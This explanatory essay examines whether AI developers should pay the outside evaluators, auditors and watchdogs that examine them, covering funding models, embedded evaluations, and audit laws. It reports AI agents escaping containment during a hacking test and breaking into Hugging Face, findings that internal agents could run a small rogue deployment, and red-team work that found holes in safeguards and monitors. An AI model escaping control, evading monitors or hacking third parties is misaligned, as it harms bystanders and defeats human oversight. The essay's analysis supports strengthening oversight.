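# Should AI developers pay for the outside evaluators and watchdogs that examine them?

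## Who examines AI developers and how they are paid

A handful of companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, train and release the most capable AI models. They test their own models before release, checking for instance whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and publish some of the results in a report called a system card. Outsiders also examine the models and the companies. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Most of them are small, and many are nonprofits. As Anthropic wrote in September 2026, there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" (quoted in CNBC, 2026).

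Supporters of developer funding point out that developers create the risk and have the money, while opponents doubt that anyone can trust an examiner paid by the company it examines. Both sides mostly agree that outside examination is worth having. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argued in *The Launch of AVERI* that even people who see AI as an ordinary technology, like electricity, should not want companies to check their own work. Anthropic gave a more practical reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions.

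### Evaluators, auditors and watchdogs

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or safety practices and reports what it finds. Its staff typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. The most prominent evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments.

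Evaluators need access above all. Before release only the developer has the model, and the public version often refuses the requests an evaluator wants to try. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave outside testers of GPT-5 early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and in several cases the model's written reasoning, which let them look for signs that it was hiding its abilities. Access can also be brief. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more. Government evaluators also have limited access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*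 (2026) reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a way round the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours but could not properly check whether the final version had closed the gap.

An auditor checks a developer against a stated standard or the developer's own commitments. Accountants have a standard to check against, but very little exists for AI. Brundage describes AEF-1, which mostly concerns testing conditions and conflicts of interest, as an early "bronze standard". His own organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), is about the closest thing to an AI auditor. It designs and pilots audits, although he says that it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly".

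One such pilot, which MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes in detail, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026 on unused prompts from an industry safety benchmark. The test ran inside an encrypted machine, so Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no score. Brundage said AVERI took no payment. Demand for audits is about to grow, because an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. If "commission" has its usual meaning, developers will hire their own auditors, which is the arrangement in dispute.

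A watchdog is a campaign group, research centre or news outlet that criticises developers without needing their cooperation. To speak freely, it must not depend on anything a developer can take away. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades developers on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

These categories overlap. METR tests models, but it also reviews the reports in which Anthropic assesses its own risks, which is closer to auditing. The distinction between evaluators and watchdogs still matters for funding. An evaluator already depends on the developer for access, so a fee adds to an existing dependence, whereas a watchdog that accepts a developer's money takes on a new one.

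### Where the money comes from

Some evaluators charge fees. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions, asks the companies it evaluates for a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also rules out pay that depends on its findings, as well as any grant or investment from a company it evaluates or expects to evaluate. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges because it does not want to subsidise private companies. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result.

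Organisations that refuse cash from AI developers often accept free credits for using their models. Developers normally charge for this use by the token, a fragment of text. METR uses a significant quantity of free tokens. It has disclosed, as NPR reported, that the tokens and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

Foundations and private donors fund most of the nonprofits. METR's supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and a number of wealthy individuals. The research group Epoch AI also relies mainly on donors, and its *Funders* lists a series of grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. People who work for AI developers also give to charity, and organisations that would all say they refuse developers' money disagree about whether these gifts count. METR bars donations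 made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. AVERI refuses cash from the companies and their executives but lists several non-executive employees and former employees among its donors. The campaign group Encode does much the same, and says it has received gifts from rank-and-file staff at every one of these companies.

Investors are a newer source of funding for evaluators. Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, in January 2026. According to Apollo Research (2026), it raised a seed round to build safety products, beginning with tools that monitor AI coding agents, while philanthropy continues to support its governance work and some of its research. It plans to offer the products first to companies at the frontier of building or using such agents, so it may hope to sell software to developers it also evaluates.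 Apollo has reserved two board seats for directors whose mandate lets them put its mission first. This helps, but the developers it evaluates may still be its customers.

Governments also fund some evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute is a state body and supports METR, which earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

| Organisation | What it is | Cash from developers | Free tokens from developers | Other support |
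|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit evaluator | No | Yes | Foundations, private donors, UK AI Security Institute, European AI Office contract |
| AVERI | Nonprofit institute that designs and pilots audits | No, except gifts from non-executive staff | Yes | Foundations, private donors |
| Apollo Research | Evaluator, for-profit since January 2026 | Yes, fees at market value | Unknown | Investors, some philanthropy |
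| Transluce | Nonprofit lab that builds oversight tools | Unknown | Unknown | Donations |
| Goodfire | Company that analyses the inner workings of models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) | AI arm of a consulting firm | Yes, Anthropic pays directly | Unknown | Accenture's other business, some of it with Anthropic |
| Vals AI | For-profit company that builds benchmarks | Unknown | Unknown | Investors ($40 million round in August 2026) |
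| UK AI Security Institute | Government evaluator | Unknown | Unknown | UK government |

METR and Apollo Research publish their own financial terms, and Brundage named AVERI's donors when he launched it. MINT Research is the source for AVERI's rule on company cash and for the list of firms that give AVERI credits. The evidence on Faculty and Vals AI comes from press reporting. The unknowns about Transluce and Goodfire probably matter most, since both now work inside OpenAI, which offers to pay every assessor. Transluce says that developers have used its systems to align models such as Anthropic's Claude 4, but the financial terms are unclear.

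### How the question became urgent in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, this problem mainly concerned specialists. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their containment during a hacking test, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share models and code. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate. They spent six days on the company's premises and published their findings on 26 August. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR took no payment. Other companies later admitted similar incidents.

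On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development and promised to place independent evaluators inside his company. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and people. Anthropic's first such partner was Faculty, and Anthropic said it would fund the work directly because the work was important and urgent.

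A scramble followed over who else should do the job. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too close to the companies. One lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. NPR found that Accenture has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its products to businesses. Some ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Evaluators who refuse payment from developers may therefore still have other ties to them.

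On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document in which they pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. How those examiners would be funded was still undecided.

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems on 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR takes no company cash, but Anthropic pays Accenture, another examiner it hosts. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they examine.

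OpenAI followed on 16 November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will assess alignment (whether the models pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring around OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help analyse and debug models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its engagement look more like a technical service than an inspection. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's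 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the access fell well short of what Altman had promised.

Keeping half a dozen skilled people inside a company for months costs much more than running a two-week test before a release. The total rises further if every signatory of the accord does it.

### Three questions that usually arrive as one

"Should developers pay?" combines the questions of whether developers should bear the cost of outside examination, whether they should choose who receives the money, and whether a given organisation should accept it. Someone can answer yes to any one of these and no to the others. For example, a person might think that developers should bear the cost but have no say in where the money goes, and that evaluators should decline it until someone sets up a funding channel that developers don't control.

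Several of these organisations hold mixed views on developer funding. Anthropic pays Faculty directly but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. Apollo charges its clients and describes this as the right approach until the field matures enough for other mechanisms. Brundage's institute refuses cash, but he has suggested pooled industry funding and a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select".

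OpenAI and Apollo both rule out payment that depends on an evaluation's results, so that point is hardly in dispute. The worry is that an evaluator who reports bad results may not be hired again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor would wonder after an unfavourable report whether their business would dry up. Freedman fears that evaluators who rely on large developers for revenue will start approving whatever they see. A contract clause about results cannot prevent that if the developer remains free to hire someone else next time, so who chooses the evaluator may matter more than who pays.

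The simplest position is that developers should pay because the risk and the profits are theirs, but this doesn't settle how the money should reach examiners. Defenders of direct payment would let the developer choose and pay its examiner, with safeguards such as fixed fees and bans on investment. Others say that examiners, or at least those whose word the public relies on, should refuse developers' money and be funded by donations or taxes. Pooled payment is a compromise in which developers pay into a common fund and someone else decides which examiners receive it. It is often combined with assignment, in which a neutral body decides who examines whom. A related proposal, which Fathom promotes and California has begun to write into law, has government license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would certify developers against safety goals. Licensing could screen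 out the worst examiners, but it leaves the question of payment open unless the law also says who chooses among the licensed bodies. Some sceptics think these proposals focus on the wrong problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also sits on Apollo's board as its first mission director, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, referring to terms of access.

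## The argument that developers owe the money

The case that developers should pay can sound like a single step. It needs several, and some of them are much firmer than others.

1. Developers create risks for other people when they train and release their most capable models.
2. Whoever creates a risk, profits from it or can easily afford to control it should pay to control it.
3. Outside examination helps to control the risks of these models.
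4. No law yet supplies enough of it.
5. The field lacks money, so more money would buy more or better examination.
6. Developers should therefore bear the cost of outside examination.

Few people will dispute that developers create risks for others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they harmed a company that had no part in the test. The argument doesn't require believing that AI might cause a catastrophe, because a smaller risk would justify a smaller bill. The companies hardly deny that they create risks either. According to CNBC, the White House accord includes the line "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

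### Polluters, beneficiaries and deep pockets

Philosophers worked out most of the relevant principles while debating who should pay to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The most popular answer is that polluters should, much as children are expected to clean up their own mess. In Blomfield's (2023) more exact version, people who contribute unjustly to a problem are responsible for fixing it, unless they have an excuse. In the climate case, a contribution is unjust when someone emits more than their fair share.

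The polluter-pays principle fits AI developers better than it fits many emitters. In the climate debate, even Caney (2009), who gives the principle an important role, finds three limitations in it and argues for a revised version. Much of that debate concerns polluters who died long ago, did not know that burning coal did any harm, or are too poor to pay. Such cases hardly arise with OpenAI or Anthropic, which are still in business, have raised tens of billions of dollars and publish reports on the dangers of their own models.

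The word "unjust" is harder to apply. Training a large model is legal, and a developer can argue that its models do far more good than harm. Nobody has defined a fair share of AI risk that a company could exceed. One reply is to drop the requirement of injustice, since a demolition firm with a valid permit still pays for the safety fence. That seems right for the modest cost of checking, but less obviously right for a larger bill, such as compensation for every harm that follows from a lawful product.

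A second difficulty is that AI risk can't be measured the way emissions can. A country can work out roughly what share of the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is its own, and so what share of the cost it owes, but nobody can say what fraction of the total risk from advanced AI comes from Google. The polluter pays principle therefore supports the claim that developers as a group should pay, but it doesn't settle how much each one owes.

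Developers are also not the only contributors. Blomfield complains that climate theorists concentrate on emissions and overlook other ways in which people unjustly contribute to the problem. Something similar could be true of AI, since chipmakers, cloud companies and investors all make it possible to train these models. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the White House accord alongside the developers. This might mean that others should pay too, but it is no reason to exempt the developers.

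Under the beneficiary pays principle, those who gain from a harmful activity should help to cover its costs, whether or not they caused it. In climate ethics, it applies to people who inherited wealth from earlier emissions. The principle adds little to the case for charging AI developers, who already owe money as creators of the risk, but it adds a lot to the case for charging their suppliers. Developers can raise huge sums without making a profit, and if AI turns out as well as they hope, patients, students and office workers will benefit too. The principle would then imply that the public should pay part of the cost.

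The remaining argument is ability to pay, which Caney considers alongside the polluter-pays principle. Large developers can afford the sums involved. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggested that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, they estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million each, which they compare to the average fees that S&P 500 companies pay their financial auditors.

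Ability to pay alone would justify charging anyone rich, including oil companies and pension funds with no connection to AI, so it needs the polluter principle to limit who owes the money. The Illinois audit law combines the two in practice, since it covers only frontier developers with large revenues. A small start-up that trained a dangerous model would create the risk without having the money, and somebody else would have to pay for the checks.

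In climate ethics these principles often assign the costs to different people, which is why several philosophers combine them. With frontier AI they mostly assign the costs to the same few companies. This makes the moral core of the argument stronger for AI than for climate, but how much each company owes remains unsettled. Miller (2009), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, distributes the costs to states first, because states can coordinate what individuals do, and treats the division within each country as a later step. By analogy, the AI industry would owe the whole bill and a coordinating body would divide it. No such body exists yet, so each company has to estimate its own share and will be tempted to set it too low.

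### What examination achieves and what the law requires

A duty to pay for outside examination only makes sense if the examination helps, and some researchers doubt how much it does. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results mean much outside the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said people still can't effectively evaluate the simplest forms of AI, and that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex.

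The evidence is better for examinations that look for holes in a developer's safeguards. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, also found several. Such vulnerabilities exist, and the company can fix them, whether or not anyone can predict how the next model will behave. Outside examination clearly helps with some risks, but it is doubtful how much it helps with others. If developers owe money for controlling the risk, some of it should probably go to research on better tests as well as to more testing.

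The claim that no law provides for outside examination is mostly true in the United States for now. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a series of failed attempts. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill at the center of much of the early fight over audits, never became law. New York's RAISE Act originally required companies to hire an outside auditor, but legislators removed that part before the governor signed it. Illinois did pass an audit requirement, but its audits don't begin until 2028 and will measure companies only against their own promises. Developers there will also have to publish summaries, as MINT Research notes. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature would go further and add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have independent auditors judge whether the largest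 developers' precautions are good enough, but Irwin thinks it unlikely to pass this session. Europe is ahead of most of these efforts, since the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act sets out situations in which developers must obtain independent assessments.

This gap in the law is the basis of a separate argument, from consistency. Dario Amodei has called for a system of third-party audits. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that "we prefer independent technical assessments to be required at the federal level". A company that believes outside oversight is necessary, and knows that nobody has yet required it, has a reason to arrange it voluntarily until somebody does.

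A developer that supports a rule requiring AI companies to fund oversight can't justify withholding the money by saying that it is waiting for the rule to bind everyone. A person can support higher taxes for schools without being a hypocrite for not donating to the local school, but that person isn't endangering the pupils. The developer's own activity makes the oversight necessary, and the developer carries on with it. Its position is more like that of a factory owner who says the chimney needs a filter but waits for Parliament to require one, which is much harder to defend.

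Consistency alone is still a weak basis for a duty to pay. It applies only to companies that have said they want oversight, so a developer could avoid the duty by saying nothing, and the most candid companies would owe the most. The accord has narrowed this loophole, since everyone who signed it pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The argument also calls for oversight rather than money, so a developer that opens its systems to an evaluator that already has funding has done much of what the argument requires.

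### Is money what the field lacks?

In July 2025 this looked like a safe assumption. Koivula and Tlaie described philanthropic funding for independent assessors as unpredictable and insufficient. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a tax filing counts one year's contributions and donors may spread a commitment over several years. But METR had not expected to raise anything like this much. It wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether, which is less than a quarter of the commitments it went on to raise.

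Its staff grew far more slowly. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person nonprofit in April 2026, and by October it still had fewer than 50 full-time employees. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's founder and head, told Business Insider that the problem was finding talent, not money. At the time, METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

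Those salaries show why money and talent are hard to separate, since the people METR wants could work for the developers instead. In an undated fundraising appeal, METR said it competes directly with AI companies for staff, and that fundraising limits its recruiting "to some degree" because of the "skyrocketing" pay they offer. The appeal probably predates the $71 million, because it invites some donations from the companies' employees, which METR now refuses. METR today promises applicants base salaries competitive with those at the top AI labs. At $503,000 each, 27 salaries would have used up the contributions of 2024. The commitments of 2026 would cover about 140 for a year. The appeal and Barnes's remark can both be right, because METR needed money to make competitive offers and, having raised it, still can't find enough people to accept them.

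If few people can do this work, extra money in the short run may mostly raise their pay. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". The shortage will get worse if Massachusetts or Congress creates a large new demand for audits. Money spent on training more people would help, but training takes years. Developers also worsen the shortage by bidding for the same people, which strengthens the moral case for making them pay something but gives less reason to expect that payment will quickly produce more evaluation.

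Smaller evaluators without METR's reputation may well be short of money. Private investors have helped one of them, Vals AI, which raised $40 million in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026. But Vals AI measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks, which paying customers want to know. It is less clear that investors would fund a company to check whether a model might escape its developer's control, since the people at risk aren't the ones buying the report.

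Public funding for AI oversight is uneven. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, while American states have much smaller budgets. Irwin reports that most people working on independent verification in the United States assume government would be too slow to do the testing itself and that politics would get in the way of funding it.

Evaluators also lack access, which outside money can't buy. Donors paid METR's staff, but its most thorough study, the Frontier Risk Report, also relied on access from developers. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this access let METR conclude, without the caveats of its earlier work, that agents inside the companies could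 plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without human permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

The premise that the field lacks money is therefore partly right. It was true of METR until recently and is probably still true of some smaller groups. In late 2026, another $20 million would help METR less than ten more good researchers or another company willing to open its systems. Developers can provide some of what they owe only in kind, such as computing time, secure rooms and engineers' time to answer questions.

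### Rivals, taxes and promises

Competition is a weak objection to paying, even if a developer's rivals don't pay. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on AI won't lose a race over 0.05% of that. Examination can hurt a company more by delaying a release or exposing something embarrassing, but this can happen whoever pays the evaluators.

The complaint could also be about fairness. The philosopher Henry Shue asked whether one party's duty to act on greenhouse gases may wait until another party acts. For AI, the answer to that kind of question depends on what the duty is. Checking Anthropic's models reduces the risk from them whether or not xAI checks its own, so a rival's failure to pay doesn't excuse Anthropic from paying for its own examination. But if Anthropic is supposed to fund the field as a whole, it could reasonably object to paying for companies that contribute nothing,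 and that is a good reason to want a law that binds all of them.

Another objection is that developers already pay taxes, and that taxes are meant to pay for protecting the public. But a haulage company pays taxes too, and still pays for its own brake inspections. Taxes fund everything the government does, and they don't rise because a company has started doing something dangerous. The objection would be stronger if the government used the money to examine advanced models on the scale required. In the United States, Trump has praised the companies' "self-policing" and signalled that he intends to let it continue. A better version of the objection is that elected governments should decide how much checking society needs and who does it, but a developer can accept that and still owe the money in the meantime.

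The most practical objection to voluntary funding is that companies can withdraw it whenever they like. An evaluator that hired twenty people on a developer's promise could be in serious trouble a year later. OpenAI has already given people reason to worry about its promises. Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI announced its agreements with assessors in November, it described them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's September pledge, which promised more. He reads this as a probable retreat, though he hopes the pilot will grow into what Altman pledged.

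The risk that a developer will stop paying is a reason for developers to commit money for several years in a form they can't easily take back, but it doesn't cancel the debt, any more than a borrower's unreliability cancels a loan. Charitable funding can also disappear, as Koivula and Tlaie warned, and METR's $71 million consists of commitments too. However, an evaluator that loses a foundation grant loses only money, whereas a developer may stop paying because it disliked the last report, and the evaluator's staff will know that while they write the next one.

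### Bearing the cost and choosing the examiner

Even if the argument succeeds and developers should pay for outside examination, it doesn't settle who should choose the examiner. People confuse the two questions because a buyer normally both pays and chooses, as when hiring a plumber. But the duty to pay for examination rests on principles about who ought to carry a burden, which have nothing to do with buying. A court can order the losing side to pay the costs of a case, but this doesn't entitle the loser to choose the judge.

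Two of the principles for making developers pay also suggest that developers should not choose their evaluators. On one, the developer owes the money because it created the risk, which also gives it an interest in hearing that the risk is small. Under the beneficiary principle, it owes the money because it profits from the models, and a bad report could reduce those profits. Ability to pay is neutral on who should choose, since wealth doesn't make a developer a better judge of evaluators.

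Developers have some legitimate reasons to want a say in who examines them. An evaluator with poor security could leak a model or help someone steal it, and a company should be able to refuse that evaluator access. This right comes from the danger of a leak, so the company would have it even if a foundation or the government paid. It is also much narrower than a free choice of examiner, because somebody else could draw up the list and the company could object to a particular evaluator for a stated security reason.

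The consistency argument gives developers a reason to act now, before any law exists, but without a law there is not yet a neutral body to choose examiners on their behalf. A developer that pays today therefore has to choose who receives the money, as Anthropic did when it hired Faculty. Such a company can fairly claim to be meeting its duty to pay, but that duty doesn't give it the right to choose, so it has to defend its choice on other grounds, such as urgency or the lack of an alternative.

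## Paying evaluators directly, with safeguards

Hardly anyone defends direct payment as ideal, and even Anthropic and Apollo Research, which use it, treat it as a stopgap. The case for it is that it works now and that a well-written contract can stop a developer from buying a favourable report.

### The case for a simple contract

OpenAI's argument for paying evaluators is mainly that it keeps enough of them in the field. OpenAI wrote in a November 2025 explanation of its approach to outside testing that assessors as a group need to be "well-funded and sustainable". Proper testing takes weeks of skilled work. If evaluators had to do it for nothing, only groups with generous donors could afford to, and skilled companies without donors would stay out.

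A contract is also quick to arrange. A common fund requires rival companies to agree on contributions, a governing body and who may receive the money. A law takes longer still. Illinois has passed one, but its first audits will not take place until 2028.

Accenture, the consulting firm that owns Faculty, also has the advantage of scale, with about 799,000 employees against fewer than 50 at METR. Few Accenture employees could evaluate an advanced model, but a firm of that size can recruit, train and vet people faster than a small nonprofit can. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, said that being part of Accenture lets it work "at a scale that can genuinely move the industry". Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, added that safety requires understanding how people use AI in the real world, which Accenture learns by installing it for clients. Both were advertising a service, but the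 point about staff is still serious, given how hard METR finds it to hire.

Defenders of direct payment can also point to financial auditing. Listed companies pay the accountants who check their books, and investors rely on the results. But accountants have detailed standards, and regulators can punish them for approving bad accounts. The comparison therefore supports direct payment only with similar safeguards, which AI evaluators mostly lack.

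A large examiner might find it easier to stay independent. Suppose an evaluator has a $2 million contract and believes it has a 90% chance of renewal after a friendly report and a 60% chance after a harsh one. The harsh report then costs it $600,000 in expected income. That is 15% of the budget of a nonprofit that spends $4 million a year, and less than a thousandth of one percent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why a large firm could ignore a threat that would frighten a small one. The person who runs the firm's Anthropic account may still feel pressure to keep the client happy if their bonus depends on that account.

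### What OpenAI and Anthropic actually do

OpenAI's offer to pay all its outside assessors seems to have grown out of a narrower practice. In July 2025, four months before it published that policy, it said in a Future of Life Institute survey (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025) that it had paid private consultants "in some instances".

The policy came with excerpts from OpenAI's contracts, which call the assessor a "Supplier" and treat the agreement's terms and conditions as OpenAI's confidential information. Unless OpenAI agrees otherwise, an assessor on these terms can't publicly disclose its pay or the conditions for ending the contract. The excerpts also give OpenAI the right to approve publications. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative, so individual assessors may have negotiated better terms.

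Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, lists the conditions of its six weeks inside the company. Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment for the pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs and supply devices and a temporary workspace. METR doesn't take developers' money either, so at least two of OpenAI's four embedded assessors are working without a fee.

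Transluce's terms also show that a developer can influence its examiner without paying it. The staff Transluce sends need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Anthropic's deal with Accenture is much larger. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, published on 18 September 2026, states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Spread evenly, that is at least $200 million a year from each company, compared with the record $71 million that METR raised in 2026. However, neither company has committed to the sum, and Accenture's announcement describes the investment as being in "AI safety", which could include a lot of work other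 than outside evaluation. The $1 billion is also not a fee that Anthropic will pay Accenture.

Accenture's share is more unusual. An examiner that puts its own money into a new line of business wants that business to grow, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will take on similar work for other developers. The prospect of those clients could make Accenture careful, since a scandal at Anthropic would deter them. It could also make Accenture agreeable, since developers may not want the same qualities in an examiner that the public does.

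Accenture's separate deal to promote Anthropic's products undermines the argument that size protects independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, nine months before Accenture became Anthropic's examiner. Unlike a small evaluator, Accenture can easily afford to lose an evaluation contract, but an unfriendly report might also damage that partnership.

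Anthropic is at least running paid and unpaid arrangements side by side, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* describes as its plan from the start. If paid and unpaid examiners study the same questions and publish their results, outsiders will be able to compare them, which would be more informative than most of the arguments for or against paying evaluators.

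### Laws that let developers hire their examiners

Direct payment could soon be set up by law as well as voluntarily, through the licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) that Fathom promotes. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the policy writer Dean Ball argued for a version that Fathom turned into model legislation.

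Supporters of private verification think that verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their methods faster. They also expect competition between verifiers to keep standards high. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the current proposals developers would typically both select and pay the verifier, so verifiers would compete for the approval of the companies they certify. Bond ratings are the best-known example of how this can lower standards. The article proposes mandatory insurance instead, which would put an insurer's own money at risk.

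| Measure | Status | Who needs an examiner | What follows from the examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | The largest frontier developers, which must retain a licensed IVO | The IVO audits risk management and reports to federal overseers |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | Companies that want certification from one of up to five approved IVOs | Certification helps in court but isn't a complete shield |
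| California SB 813 | Accounts conflict | Developers that want legal protection | A shield from tort liability, meaning lawsuits over harm |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, audits from 2028 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | A compliance audit and a published summary |

It is unclear whether SB 813 became law. AI Frontiers wrote that it had failed in this year's session, but later reports describe it as signed. The later reports may well be right, since California's governor signs many bills after the session ends, but only the state's official record would settle it. The design is worth discussing either way, because similar bills are likely to follow. Virginia has already told a state commission to study the model.

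Some of these measures would be more vulnerable to a friendly examiner than others. The Illinois audits, which hold companies to their own promises, will often check facts, such as whether the company ran a test before release, and an auditor who misreports a fact risks getting caught. The verifier in SB 813, a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general, would have much more discretion because it would set the standards itself. A verifier that wanted more customers could write an easier standard and apply it honestly.

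The consequences of a lenient examination also differ between the laws. In Illinois, the public gets a misleading summary. Under SB 813, an injured person could lose a lawsuit they would otherwise have won, so the developer has more reason to look for an easy verifier in the case where one does the most damage. Connecticut's version is milder because certification helps a company in court without ending the case. A judge could presumably still hear evidence that the certificate was worthless.

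Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would report to federal overseers, who could compare the reports and notice a verifier that never finds anything. The others lack this feature or have it only in a weaker form. Overseers can only do this if they have enough expertise to read the reports critically, and a shortage of that expertise is what led people to propose private verifiers. Connecticut's cap of five verifiers has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because a company that one verifier turns down has at most four others to try.

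A government can also revoke a verifier's licence. The verifier would then lose all its clients, which would hurt it far more than losing one. This safeguard works only if officials are willing to use it, which is less certain if only a few verifiers exist and developers legally need one.

### The Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of twelve research organisations including METR and Transluce, has made the most detailed attempt to write safeguards for these relationships. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared as an open letter on 18 September 2026, the same day that Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. It had more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several others run evaluation organisations, so people who would work under these rules helped to promote them.

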